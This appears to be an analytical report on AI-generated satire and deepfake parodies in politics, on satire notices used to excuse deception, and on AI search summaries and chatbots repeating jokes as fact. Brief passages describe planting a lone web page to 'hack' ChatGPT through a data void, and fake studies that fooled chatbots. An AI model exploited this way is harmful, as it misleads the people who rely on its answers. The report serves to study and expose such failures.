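The tweet may have had little effect on Eli Lilly's share price, although many people remember it for causing a fall. Mendoza (2022), in *A fake Eli Lilly tweet drove its stock down and reignited anger*, reported that the stock "plunged" the following day, but much of the healthcare sector fell with it. InvestorPlace's *Why Are Healthcare Stocks Down Today?* put Eli Lilly's loss at nearly 5% and the losses of Merck, Bristol-Myers Squibb and UnitedHealth at around 4%. The difference of about one percentage point could easily have another cause. The joke might have hurt the whole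 sector by reminding investors of public anger over drug prices, but that would not readily explain the fall in UnitedHealth, an insurer that would save money if insulin were free.

The timing also weakens the case that the tweet caused Eli Lilly's loss in market value. The tweet appeared at 1:36 p.m. in New York on a Thursday, and the company had denied it before trading opened on Friday. *Account Verification on Social Media* places the loss of billions before the tweet's removal on Thursday night, which conflicts with the other reports. It also calls the causal link "difficult to ascertain", and Fortune (2022) likewise found it unclear. The tweet's political effect was more obvious. Cardiovascular Business' *Elon Musk and Eli Lilly* describes how Senator Bernie Sanders and others used the company's apology to attack the price of its insulin.

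### Officials

In an interview that the All-In Podcast published on 15 September 2026, Vice President JD Vance asked American voters to "give us another chance" in the midterm elections. Five days later, a TikTok account called goodguy.ai posted a video in which an AI-generated Vance admits that "things are bad", complains about the price of petrol and the war in Iran, and asks for a second chance. The account labelled the video as AI-generated. Less than five hours later, somebody posted it on X with the caption "this has 2 million likes on TikTok".

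X users learned that the video was popular but not that it was artificial. One humour cue survived because it was inside the frame. A picture of a couch surrounded by a heart hangs behind the fake Vance, and Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) connects it to a false story that his memoir describes sex with a couch. A viewer who has never heard the story sees only odd decoration. Lead Stories calls the video an apparent spoof but reports no satire label, and the TikTok account describes its owner only as a creator, "AI storyteller" and patriot, so the evidence of comic intent is in the video itself. The figure of two million likes comes from the person who reposted the video. Lead Stories published its correction the next day.

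On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, an American YouTuber who calls himself Mr Reagan, posted an altered version of the advert that launched Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. He kept many of the pictures but replaced her narration with an AI imitation that calls her a "diversity hire" and says she doesn't know "the first thing about running the country". ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice* reports that Kohls labelled the video as parody from the start, on both YouTube and X.

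Elon Musk, who owns X and had endorsed Donald Trump, posted the video the same day with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. His post received 130 million views, far more than the original. By late Sunday he had made clear that the video was satire and pinned Kohls's post to the top of his profile. Some users proposed a community note on Musk's post, but none had appeared by the time of the ABC News report.

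Experts disagreed about whether the video fooled people. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, but that hearing the words in her voice made the video more powerful. Rob Weissman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, was certain that most viewers would not assume it was a joke. Indicator, a newsletter on digital deception, agreed with Farid and doubted that the video had deceived anyone a warning label would have helped.

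None of them cited a survey of viewers. Farid's view seems more likely for people who watched the whole video, because few candidates would advertise their own incompetence and Musk's emoji was a slight hint that it was a joke. Weissman's is more plausible for people who heard only a few seconds. Indicator noticed that even on YouTube, where Kohls had disclosed his use of AI, viewers saw the notice only if they clicked "more" in the description. The video later became the subject of lawsuits over state deepfake laws. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) presents Kohls's side.

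Viewers could misunderstand "Trump Gaza" without believing that the footage was real. On 4 February 2025 Trump proposed moving the Palestinians out of Gaza and turning it into the "Riviera of the Middle East". Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, who run a video company in Los Angeles, used the proposal as their subject while testing an AI tool. In eight hours they made a video of Gaza as a resort, with bearded dancers in bikinis, Musk eating pita and a golden statue of Trump. Avital said that the friends who first saw it all understood the satire (Nolan, 2025, *Trump Gaza AI video creators say they intended for it to be satire*).

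Vromen then posted the video to his Instagram account, which has 138,000 followers, but removed it after about three hours. According to NBC10 Boston's *'Trump Gaza' AI video creators say...*, he told NBC News that some brands "didn't understand" the context. A few pro-Israel accounts shared it in the following days without much effect. On 25 February Trump posted it on Truth Social and Instagram with no caption. The makers don't know how he got it.

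Dawn's *Trump's controversial Gaza Riviera AI video was meant as satire, creator says* reports that the video had more than 15 million views on Instagram alone. Some commenters asked whether somebody had hacked the president's accounts, while others treated the video as a serious statement of his plans. OPB (2025) carried an NPR report in which a 20-year-old in Gaza answered, "We won't be lured by a few statues and money". Faye Nemer, who heads a Michigan chamber of commerce and had voted for Trump, asked him to take the video down.

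The golden statue in the "Trump Gaza" video mocked Trump when the video's makers, Avital and Vromen, showed it to their friends. When Trump posted the video himself, the statue looked like boasting. An AI label would not have prevented this misreading, because viewers misjudged whose opinion the video expressed. To Vima's *Trump Shares AI-Generated 'Trump Gaza' Video* notes that Trump neither commented on the video nor disclosed its origin. Avital and Vromen corrected the misreading in interviews in early March.

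The video makers' intentions were not purely satirical. Avital told The Guardian that he was mocking a "megalomaniac idea". But Vromen considered Trump's proposal one of the few forward-thinking ideas for the region, and told NBC News that the video had "mixed intentions", including to suggest that there might be a vision behind the plan. Trump may therefore have noticed a favourable message that Vromen intended.

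### Events

On 23 November 2026 a Facebook page called Branson Area Breaking News posted a story that explorers had found a passenger jet in a cave under the Ozark Mountains in Missouri. According to the story, the jet had vanished 13 years earlier with 212 people on board, and none of them were in it when it was found. The page lists itself as satire, but an account on X posted the story the next day without saying so, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Story Says Plane Missing 13 Years Found In Ozark Cave* (2026). An invisible watermark showed that the picture had been made or edited with OpenAI's tools.

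The X post dropped the satire label but kept almost everything else. The picture still had the page's name on it, but the name sounds like a local television station. The text still included the detail that the cave's entrances were far too small for the aircraft. That ought to give the joke away, but the story presents it as a puzzle for investigators, as a sincere article about an unexplained mystery would. Lead Stories does not estimate how many people believed it.

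Readers can also notice a sign that something is a joke but mistake it for something else. In November 2026 a British court sentenced the comedian Russell Brand to ten and a half years in prison for rape and sexual assault. Six days later an X user shared a poster for a supposed march in London on 5 December to "Free Russel Brand", which misspelt his first name and portrayed him as a messiah. The next day another user reposted it, wondered how many "conspiracy weirdos" would attend and joked that some of them might be able to spell his name. This user seems to have blamed the misspelling on Brand's supporters. Lead Stories' *Misspelled 'Free Russel Brand' Poster Does NOT Advertise A Real December 5 March* (2026) quotes the first user's complaint that people had missed the irony. It does not report that AI made the poster.

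There is much better evidence that people believed an AI-generated picture of a South Korean wolf. On 8 April 2026 a two-year-old wolf called Neukgu dug out of a zoo in Daejeon. Within hours a 40-year-old man posted an AI-generated picture of it trotting along a street. The city government and major news outlets shared the picture, according to The Star's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026). PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026) reports that the search team moved because of it, that officials showed it at a press briefing and that the city sent residents an emergency text message. Searchers caught the real wolf after nine days.

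Police arrested the man on suspicion of obstructing official duties by deception. The only evidence that he was joking is his statement, reported in Asia Business Daily's *I Did It for Fun*, that he had done it for fun, which he made after police had identified him. The picture was at most a prank, since it criticised nobody. Nothing in it looked out of place, because people in Daejeon were expecting to see a wolf in the street. It had no humour cue that a repost would have had to remove before the authorities believed it.

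## Deceptive content defended as satire

The man who made the picture of the escaped wolf said he did it for fun. Such a claim is hard to disprove because it is about intent, and people who meant to deceive can make it just as easily.

Calling deceptive content satire works best as an excuse when the maker prepares it in advance. The maker presents an allegation that many people are ready to believe, such as a politician's admission of taking bribes, and adds a satire notice that few of them will read. Some viewers go on believing the allegation if nobody objects. If somebody does, the maker can point to the notice, insist that the joke was obvious and accuse the critic of having no sense of humour, which shifts the argument from whether the allegation is true to whether the joke was clear.

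Failed satire and deliberate deception can look the same, so it helps to ask whether the maker would be satisfied if everybody understood the content. A satirist loses something when people miss the joke, as Solo Avital did when viewers took his "Trump Gaza" video, which mocked Donald Trump, for the president's own boast. A swindler who advertises a gadget that doesn't exist, however, earns nothing from viewers who see through the advert. The Pumpkin Empress, who invited readers to "feel free to fall for it", is a borderline case, since part of the fun was watching them do so.

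### The Partido Popular's video

In October 2026, about five weeks before a general election in Spain, the main opposition party, the conservative Partido Popular (PP), posted a video of AI-generated likenesses of people linked to the governing Socialist party, the PSOE. Barrionuevo (2026), in *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE*, counted six, including Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, and former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero. Público's *El PSOE estudia demandar al PP tras suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026) also names former senior party official Santos Cerdán, former spokeswoman Montse Mínguez and former party member Leire Díez. El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026) identifies the sixth as former minister José Luis Ábalos.

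Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), which summarises a report The Guardian published on 23 October, describes likenesses that admitted to such things as paying for sex and taking kickbacks. The fake Gómez talked about getting a university post thanks to her husband's job, and the fake Zapatero about hiding jewellery in a safe. Both lines alluded to ongoing investigations in which Gómez and Zapatero have denied wrongdoing. Viewers who followed the news closely would recognise the accusations, but others might half remember them and think that the two had finally confessed.

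The video carried a notice at the bottom, in tiny and almost transparent letters, that it had been created with AI. The notice did not identify the video as satire, so a viewer who managed to read it would learn how the party had made the pictures but would still have to work out that nobody had said the words. By 23 October the video had almost two million views.

The video did have a comic form. One of its lines seems to be the phrase in the title of El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026), which means roughly "If taking kickbacks is for lefties, I'm a lefty". Politicians don't usually turn their crimes into slogans, so that line is a good cue that the video is meant to be funny. The remarks about the university post and the jewellery are less absurd, because people really had accused Gómez and Zapatero of similar things.

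Borja Sémper, a PP spokesman, told reporters that there would be a problem if the party had maliciously tried to make people believe the characters were real. But he said "everyone can see" that the video used digital tools to highlight the Socialists' hypocrisy. Barrionuevo reports that he also defended the video's "originality".

The party itself may not have called the video satire. According to El Español's headline, the PP invoked "the right to satire", but that is the newspaper's description. Sémper's quoted defence instead rests on a charge of hypocrisy, as does the party's justification in El Plural's *El PP traspasa todos los límites al suplantar con IA la identidad* (2026). Much of the coverage still treated the dispute as one about satire.

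Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, disagreed that everyone could see the video wasn't real. He called it "a colossal lie" and said that people who aren't used to AI could very easily confuse it with reality. He also objected to a party posting it on its official accounts. López belonged to the government that the video attacked, and neither he nor Sémper cited any survey of viewers. But Sémper's claim was harder to support because it was about everyone. If one view in fifty misled somebody, about 40,000 views would have done so by the end of the first week.

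José Javier Olivas, who researches populism and conspiracy theories at Spain's National University for Distance Education, said that attributing invented words to people "qualifies for disinformation". This is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of disinformation, which requires an intention to deceive, unless the faint notice counts as evidence of that intention.

The newspaper El País asked nine legal experts, and most of them concluded that the video was legal. Bot Mutiny gives two of their reasons: the party had labelled the video as AI-generated, and the overall tone was one of political satire. The first reason is uncomfortable because the label can have done little to help viewers, many of whom probably never saw it. One of the nine, the criminal lawyer Juan Antonio Lascuraín, added that whether the video was ethically or politically appropriate was "quite another matter".

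### What the electoral board and the courts decided

Díez was the first of the six to take legal action. On 23 October she filed a complaint accusing the PP of defamation and digital identity theft and demanding that it take the video down immediately. The Guardian interpreted her likeness in the video as an allusion to accusations that she had worked to undermine judges and police for the Socialists' benefit. In November a civil court in Madrid summoned the PP to a conciliation hearing with her, according to Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026). Conciliation is an attempt to settle a dispute without a trial, so the summons did not mean the court agreed with her.

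Sánchez confirmed on 28 October that Gómez had also filed a complaint over the video, according to *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo* (Cruz Martín, 2026). *El PP de Feijóo responde a la denuncia de Begoña Gómez* (Zahinos González, 2026) reports that the PP replied by asking whether the PSOE had reported Díez yet. The reply turned attention back to the Socialists' scandals and did not address whether anyone had mistaken the video for a confession.

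The PSOE took its own complaint to the Central Electoral Board, Spain's highest electoral authority, and asked it to refer the video to prosecutors. The board refused, finding that the video did not breach the transparency rules for parties. *La Junta Electoral abre expediente a Tellado* (Aduriz, 2026) reported the decision on 19 November, ten days before Spain voted.

On 3 December the judge María de Torres declined to admit Gómez's complaint. *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP* (Público, 2026) quotes her finding that there had been no harassment or humiliation and that the videos did not amount to any crime. One of her reasons was that Gómez had taken part in the PSOE's campaign, which she took to show that Gómez's life had not changed at all and that there had been no harassment (Pozas, 2026, *El juzgado rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*). The judge also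 considered the video protected as free expression and political criticism, even though it attributed a false sentence to Gómez about her university post (Barrionuevo, 2026, *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*).

In the headline of *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026), the judge protects "electoral satire", but the reported reasoning does not depend on the video being satire. Harassment depends on what happened to Gómez, and the fact that she carried on campaigning does not show whether voters believed the video. The electoral board considered a party's duty to be transparent, which is closer to that question, but it evidently did not regard the faint notice as a breach. A party that wants to do the same again can now cite two favourable decisions, neither of which required the party to show that its audience understood the joke.

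By the time of the ruling, Sánchez was only acting prime minister. ESdiario, which published Rodríguez Corchado's article, reported the same day that PP leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo had begun talks on a new government with Santiago Abascal, leader of the far-right party Vox. There is no reason to credit the video with this, since most polls already had the PP winning when The Guardian reported on the video in October.

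### Campaign parodies in the United States

American campaigns were using AI against their opponents in the same months, before the midterm elections of November 2026. In *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, a July report for the broadcaster NPR, Jackson (2026) covers Michigan, one of the states that regulate AI in campaigns. He asks whether AI campaign parodies are political satire or "something darker", and suggests that state rules may not change what people see.

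The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified more than 200 AI-generated adverts in the run-up to the midterms, the vast majority tied to Republicans. Its co-director, Erika Franklin Fowler, told The Guardian that the project had found less than $50,000 of spending on such adverts in the whole 2024 cycle. She added that much of the AI use carried no disclaimer.

These figures cover AI adverts in general, and an advert can use AI to draw a crowd or a factory without parodying anybody. They show that Republicans used the technology much more, but not that a larger share of their adverts misled people. They also can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because one is a number of adverts and the other is an amount in dollars.

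Unlike the PP, a campaign that runs an advert with no disclaimer cannot say that it warned viewers, so a claim of parody has to rest on the content and on who posted it. Knowing who posted it can help viewers, because voters expect a party to attack its rivals and have reason to be suspicious of an opponent's confession on the party's own account. Christopher Kohls, the YouTuber who altered Kamala Harris's advert, labelled his video as parody but had no official party account to give viewers that clue. A repost can hide the original source. The source may also make the confession more convincing, as López's complaint implies, if viewers assume that a large party would not dare to invent one.

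### Satire notices and advertising income

Some publishers of invented stories are more interested in advertising income than in political influence. They post a startling claim on a social network with a link to a website full of automatically placed adverts, and they earn a little from each visit. They don't care whether readers end up misinformed, but a story about a celebrity's arrest attracts more visitors if people believe it, so they have a financial reason not to make the joke obvious.

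A satire notice can protect a page's income. According to Lead Stories' policy, when one of Facebook's partner fact-checkers rates a post "False", Facebook shows the post to fewer people and notifies those who try to share it. If a page repeatedly publishes such posts, Facebook reduces the reach of the whole page and eventually bars it from advertising and earning money on the platform. Most of these penalties do not apply to a post rated "Satire", so the owner of a page of invented stories has a financial reason to want that rating, whether or not the stories are funny. The reason is weaker in the United States, where Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped using outside fact-checkers in 2025.

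Lead Stories tries to stop publishers from getting its "Satire" rating too easily. It describes "offbeat" stories about strange crimes, weird accidents or bizarre sex acts, which imitate a journalist's style and appear on sites with "news" in their names. These stories mostly don't criticise anyone, so the fact-checkers don't count them as satire in the strict sense. They still give a story the rating if readers can see that it is fiction without scrolling or clicking. If the only warning is in a footer or on another page, they rate the story "False".

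The self-described satire page behind the story of a passenger jet in an Ozark cave is an awkward case. The story was an odd mystery with no clear target, which closely matches the description, but nothing in the fact-check indicates that the page earned money from it or wanted anyone to believe it.

*Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced a network of 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that used AI to invent stories about politics, celebrities and sport for readers in Canada, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. The pages had published 355,296 posts since 2025, including 3,919 on a single day in May 2026. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each, a modest number that explains why the operators needed so many posts. Companies and public bodies unknowingly funded the operation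 because Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges placed their adverts on its websites.

The researchers also checked 5,894 posts from the network's Canadian news pages and found 54% of them false or unsupported. A typical post combined a real topic with an invented quotation or statistic, or with a dramatised account of an event that never happened. The operators reused one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties.

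The study's executive summary describes the stories as fabricated news and does not mention satire notices. The network is therefore good evidence of how much invented news AI can supply to advertisers, but not of how often the people running such pages falsely claim they are satire.

Earning money doesn't make a satirist dishonest either, unless the income depends on people being fooled. The Onion is a business, and the creator of the Basin Creek retirement village sold T-shirts that people could want even if they knew the village was fictional.

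### Signs of bad faith

Outsiders cannot see intent, so they have to infer it from what the maker did. A missing comic point is perhaps the most natural thing to look for. If nobody can explain what a story mocks, it is probably not satire. The templates in the Facebook network are a good example, because a story that fits politicians of either party equally well is unlikely to criticize any of them.

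But a checker who doesn't get a joke will conclude that there isn't one, as editors at the Beijing Evening News did with The Onion. Deadpan satire is especially easy to misread this way because its writers leave out the exaggeration that would help an outsider. Reusing a template can also be the joke. Since 2014, The Onion has republished almost the same article after mass shootings. In it, Americans say that nothing can prevent what regularly happens only in their country.

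The PP's video has a stronger claim to being satire than its critics acknowledge, because it had a recognisable target, made an argument about hypocrisy, and seems to have included at least one joke.

The notice's small size weakens the claim that the work was satire. A satirist who uses no notice may simply trust the audience, but a notice that hardly anyone can read is more suspicious, because the maker has thought about warning viewers and then made the warning useless. Sémper's own defence makes this harder to excuse. If everyone could already see that the confessions were artificial, a legible notice would have spoiled nothing. It would have made a difference only to viewers who might otherwise have been fooled.

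A small AI label on a deadpan sketch may show only that the comedian disliked having to include it. Where a law or a platform requires a label, a comedian who considers it an ugly interruption will make it as small as the rules allow, as film-makers do with legal text. This explanation is more convincing for a sketch about a talking dog than for a video in which a real person is shown admitting to a crime.

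Repeated deception is weaker evidence of intent to deceive than it seems. A satirist who fools the public once may have misjudged the audience, and one who does it every week presumably knows what will happen. But a site as widely read as The Babylon Bee will fool some people with almost anything, so counting incidents makes the most successful satirists look the guiltiest. The share of viewers who were fooled would be a fairer measure, but outsiders seldom know how many people saw a piece or how many believed it.

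A maker's response to a misunderstanding is more informative, because by then the maker knows about it. The Pumpkin Empress added a note saying "this never happened" to the pictures of satanic story hours. When publishers object to a "False" rating, Lead Stories invites them to make the fiction clearer, for instance by moving a disclaimer to where readers can see it or adding a line that the story is untrue, and promises to reconsider. An honest satirist can do this in a few minutes, but it would lose visitors for a publisher who depends on being believed. The PP defended its video after a minister told the party that people might take it for real and Díez accused the party of stealing her identity.

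Deadpan comedians have traditionally refused to explain their jokes, and on the parody website Landover Baptist, some readers' confusion is part of the entertainment. A satirist may also reasonably think that a correction would concede too much to a critic who understood the joke and disliked it. Politicians have a motive to claim that a video that embarrasses them is confusing the public.

Any one sign of deception can easily mislead. In an invented example, nine in ten deceivers hide their notices, and so do two in ten honest satirists. Among 10 deceivers and 100 satirists, 9 deceivers and 20 satirists would hide them, so most of the people suspected on this sign alone would be innocent. If a second sign had the same error rates and was unrelated to the first, about 8 deceivers and only 4 satirists would show both. Real signs are probably related, however, because a deadpan writer who hates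 notices probably hates corrections too. A fact-checker who wants to spare such writers can rate the claim false without judging the maker's motives.

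## AI search tools and chatbots that repeat jokes as fact

Readers who doubt a story can search Google, which now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. Many people ask a chatbot instead. These tools can expose a false story, but if a tool takes its answer from the joke itself, readers may end up more convinced that the story is true.

### How a joke becomes an answer

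A chatbot without web access answers from what it learned in training, while a search tool looks for pages first. According to Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, the language model behind the summaries works with Google's ranking system and should show only information that top web results support. Such a system interprets the question and decides whether to write a summary. It then retrieves pages or posts, extracts statements that seem to answer the question, and rewrites them as a short, neutral text with links.

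The last two steps remove most of the cues that an article is a joke. An article on a satirical site comes with the outlet's name, a silly headline and several paragraphs that get more and more absurd. A summary may keep only one sentence of it, in the same neutral tone as factual information.

The system could catch the joke at any step. It could decline to answer a question that only a joke would answer. During retrieval, it could exclude known satire sites, though this would miss copies on other sites. When extracting a statement, it could check the rest of the page for possible signs of satire, such as a tag or a ridiculous second paragraph. It could then look for an independent report of the same event. Finally, it could keep the attribution, because "The Onion joked that geologists recommend rocks" would not mislead readers. If the system still misses the joke, the reader can follow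 the link to check the source.

### Google's advice to eat rocks

Molloy (2024) reports in *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion* that The Onion published its article about eating rocks in 2021. ResFrac, a geological software company, later posted the text on its website. In May 2024, soon after Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, users asked how many rocks they should eat. The Journal (2024) quotes the answer, which cited geologists at the University of California, Berkeley: "you should eat at least one small rock per day". The answer also repeated a fictional doctor's advice and suggested hiding rocks in ice cream and peanut butter.

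Many screenshots of absurd AI Overviews from that month were fake, as Google pointed out, but this one was real. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that AI Overviews were suggesting people eat one to three rocks a day.

Google explained that almost nobody had asked the question before and that hardly any serious page discussed it, a situation it calls a "data void". The AI Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that did. The rule that top results must support an answer didn't prevent the error, because the joke was the top result. ResFrac's copy also removed The Onion's name, the clearest sign that the advice was satire, and put the advice on the website of a company with expertise in rocks. A filter that blocked only The Onion's site would have missed this copy.

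Google announced more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, limits on the use of satire and humour, and restrictions on using user-written posts that could give misleading advice. The company also reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it does not measure how often the summaries repeated jokes.

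### Grok and the bricks

In April 2024 the basketball player Klay Thompson shot very badly in a game for the Golden State Warriors. In basketball slang, a "brick" is a missed shot that hits the rim. X users repeatedly posted the same mock statement, which is reproduced on Know Your Meme. In it, a shaken homeowner is "ok" after someone vandalised the house with bricks, calls the sheriff and names Thompson as the culprit.

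Grok, the chatbot built into X, turned this into a news item. Awful Announcing quotes Grok's report that authorities were investigating, that there were no injuries and that the incidents had "left the community shaken". Each detail seems to come from a line of the joke, rewritten in police-report language. Grok also mentioned "several individuals" with damaged houses, presumably because so many users had posted the text. Basketball fans could tell from the repetition that this was a running gag, but Grok's summary treated the repetition as corroboration.

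A system could have caught the joke by recognising the slang or by requiring a report from the police or a local newspaper. A list of satirical sites would not have helped, because no satirical outlet was involved. The item carried a notice that Grok "can make mistakes" and that users should verify its output. The Decoder (2024) describes a similar error, in which Grok took seriously some jokes about New York's mayor sending police officers to "shoot" an earthquake. Unlike Google, X does not seem to have published an explanation or a list of changes.

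### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Google's AI still presented a joke as fact after the company introduced limits on satire. On 1 April 2025, Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, searched for his old April Fools' stories. In 2020 he had invented a Guinness World Record for the most roundabouts per square kilometre, and Google's AI presented it as real, according to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*.

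Black marked the story as a prank on the afternoon he published it. But a larger news website copied it the next day and kept it online despite his efforts, and a learner-driver website also repeated the claim. His correction did not change those copies. The AI Overview included the word "reportedly", which attributes the claim to someone else but does not identify it as a joke.

In June 2025 the comedian Janel Comeau found that Google and Meta AI were both repeating her article "Cape Breton to create new, more annoying time zone between Atlantic and Newfoundland time", written for the Canadian satirical site The Beaverton. Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025) shows that Google's answer put the zone 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia and 18 minutes behind Newfoundland. These figures add up to the real half-hour difference, so checking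 the arithmetic would not expose the joke. Google's quoted answer also omitted the word "annoying", which would have exposed it. By 11 June the AI answer had disappeared from Daily Hive's search, and an ordinary time-zone website came first.

The source was the original article on a satirical site, unlike ResFrac's page. Google had said about a year before the error that it had limited such content. In *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, Olson (2025) passed Comeau's account to a mailing list about time-zone data and warned subscribers to watch for Cape Breton on 1 April 2026.

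Naming the source does not always prevent this confusion either. That same June, Radio France tested Google's chatbot Gemini for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The tester asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute and told Gemini to use Radio France sources where possible. Gemini named the comedy segment "Charline Explodes the Facts" as its source and quoted its lewd joke about Musk's right arm as if it were reporting. It also added words to another line from the segment and linked to a video by The Telegraph that contained none of this. Gemini did not say that the segment was comedy, though French listeners might recognise it from the title.

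Journalists in the study found a significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers from four assistants. The problems included missing links and poor context, so the figure does not measure how often the assistants mistook satire for fact.

Evidence on newer systems is mixed. For two weeks in February 2026, Stanford HAI, a research institute, asked six chatbots 150 questions a day about that day's BBC news, and the best answered more than 95% correctly. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concluded that chatbots and search engines had done "surprisingly well" on 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. But when Full Fact began routinely asking chatbots about claims it was checking in 2026, some chatbots mistook political banners made with AI for real ones and accepted a fake poster as the work of a council.

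A single page can still be enough to mislead a chatbot when nothing contradicts it. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote on his little-read personal website that competitive hot dog eating was very popular among technology journalists, and cited a contest in South Dakota. He confirms in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he used the article to "hack" ChatGPT. He had created a data void much like the one around eating rocks.

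None of these later tests measured how current tools handle a set of published satirical articles. The weakness that led tools to repeat jokes as fact persisted into 2026, but how often they still do so is unknown.

### Automatic satire detection

A search company that wants to leave out satire needs software that can recognise it. This software is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, trained on examples that people have labelled as satirical or factual. Older classifiers counted words and measured style, while later ones also looked for absurd combinations of ideas or compared a headline with its picture. A large language model can classify text by following a written instruction, with or without further training on examples.

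The easiest way to get labelled examples is to label everything from The Onion as satire and everything from a news agency as factual. The labels then match the outlets exactly, so a classifier can predict them from the habits of The Onion's writers as well as from the jokes. It may do very well on new articles from The Onion but badly on a satirical site it has never encountered. It may also mistake a sincere article in The Onion's style for satire.

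*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 study by McHardy and colleagues in which classifiers relied on superficial traces of the source. McHardy's team countered this with adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information that reveals the publisher and so pushes it towards using the content.

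Smădu and colleagues tested satire detection on about 13,900 sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news, which people had labelled individually. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags, and used software to mix in English, German, French or Italian, as many Romanians abroad do when they speak. Experts then checked a set of 391 mixed sentences.

The researchers scored models with macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for satire and fact. The F1 score for each category is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of items the model put in the category that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging there that the model found. A model that called everything satire would score only 33% on a set divided equally between satire and fact.

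| Model | Macro-F1 on the checked sentences |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without extra training | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained on mixed sentences | 72.6% |

Newer models were not reliably better, and a model that anyone can download beat all of OpenAI's models after being trained on similar sentences. The checked set is small, however, because its 391 sentences are variants of at most 50 originals. A search tool also has an easier task because it can use the whole article, the names and the web address.

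The most common error was labeling ordinary news as satire. On the larger set, GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged between 26% and 30% of factual sentences, depending on how the researchers had mixed the languages. The older Gemma 3 27B flagged almost 98% of them when random words were in another language. If one retrieved sentence in a hundred were satirical, a detector that caught every joke but wrongly flagged 27% of factual sentences would discard about 27 factual sentences for each joke.

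Language models can misinterpret satire even when the prompt identifies it as satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) gave models articles from The Onion and the Australian site The Betoota Advocate, told them that the articles were satirical and asked what real event or habit each one mocked. About half of the answers from four small models got the lowest score. Many restated invented characters as fact. For a joke about a woman who stops scrolling to announce that she will read 20 books, one model's answer gave her a career in recruitment and more than 38,000 Instagram followers.

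Two much larger OpenAI models averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 on the Australian articles, while the small ones averaged about 2. Another AI model did the scoring, but on this question it agreed fairly well with three human annotators. The small models' low scores matter because a company that summarises billions of searches has an obvious reason to prefer small, cheap models.

### From joke to summary to citation

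Suppose somebody uses AI to write a joke about a company and posts it on a new website. An AI summary repeats the claim, a blogger cites the summary, and the next summary cites the blogger. The claim now appears to have three sources, all of which go back to the joke.

An AI summary that repeats a joke as fact does not confirm the story, because the summary and the joke are not independent sources. For example, a reader might think a story has a 20% chance of being true. A report from an independent source that is five times as likely to report the story if it is true than if it is false should raise that to about 56%. A summary that would repeat the story either way should leave it at 20%.

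AI summaries have repeated false claims as fact, but in the documented cases nobody has gone on to cite one as confirmation of an AI-generated joke. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* gives four examples in which Google's summaries repeated false claims that had circulated with video clips. Google told Full Fact that its visual search had found posts combining the images with false information, which then fed into the summary. A joke reposted without its original caption could be repeated as fact in the same way, because the summary would draw on the misleading reposts.

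In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg posted two invented studies of bixonimania, a fake eye condition supposedly caused by screens. The papers were full of jokes. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the lead author's name meant "lying loser", and Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* lists the University of Fellowship of the Ring among the funders. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real, Futurism reports. Three researchers in India later cited the studies in the journal Cureus, which retracted their paper, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. Because the researchers cited the fake studies rather than a chatbot, the case does not show that they took a chatbot's answer as confirmation.

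The Verge reported that chatbots were also using Grokipedia, Musk's AI-generated encyclopedia, as a source. Taha Yasseri, who studies technology and society at Trinity College Dublin, warned that this could reinforce errors. His warning describes a risk rather than a documented case of a chatbot repeating an AI-written joke as fact.

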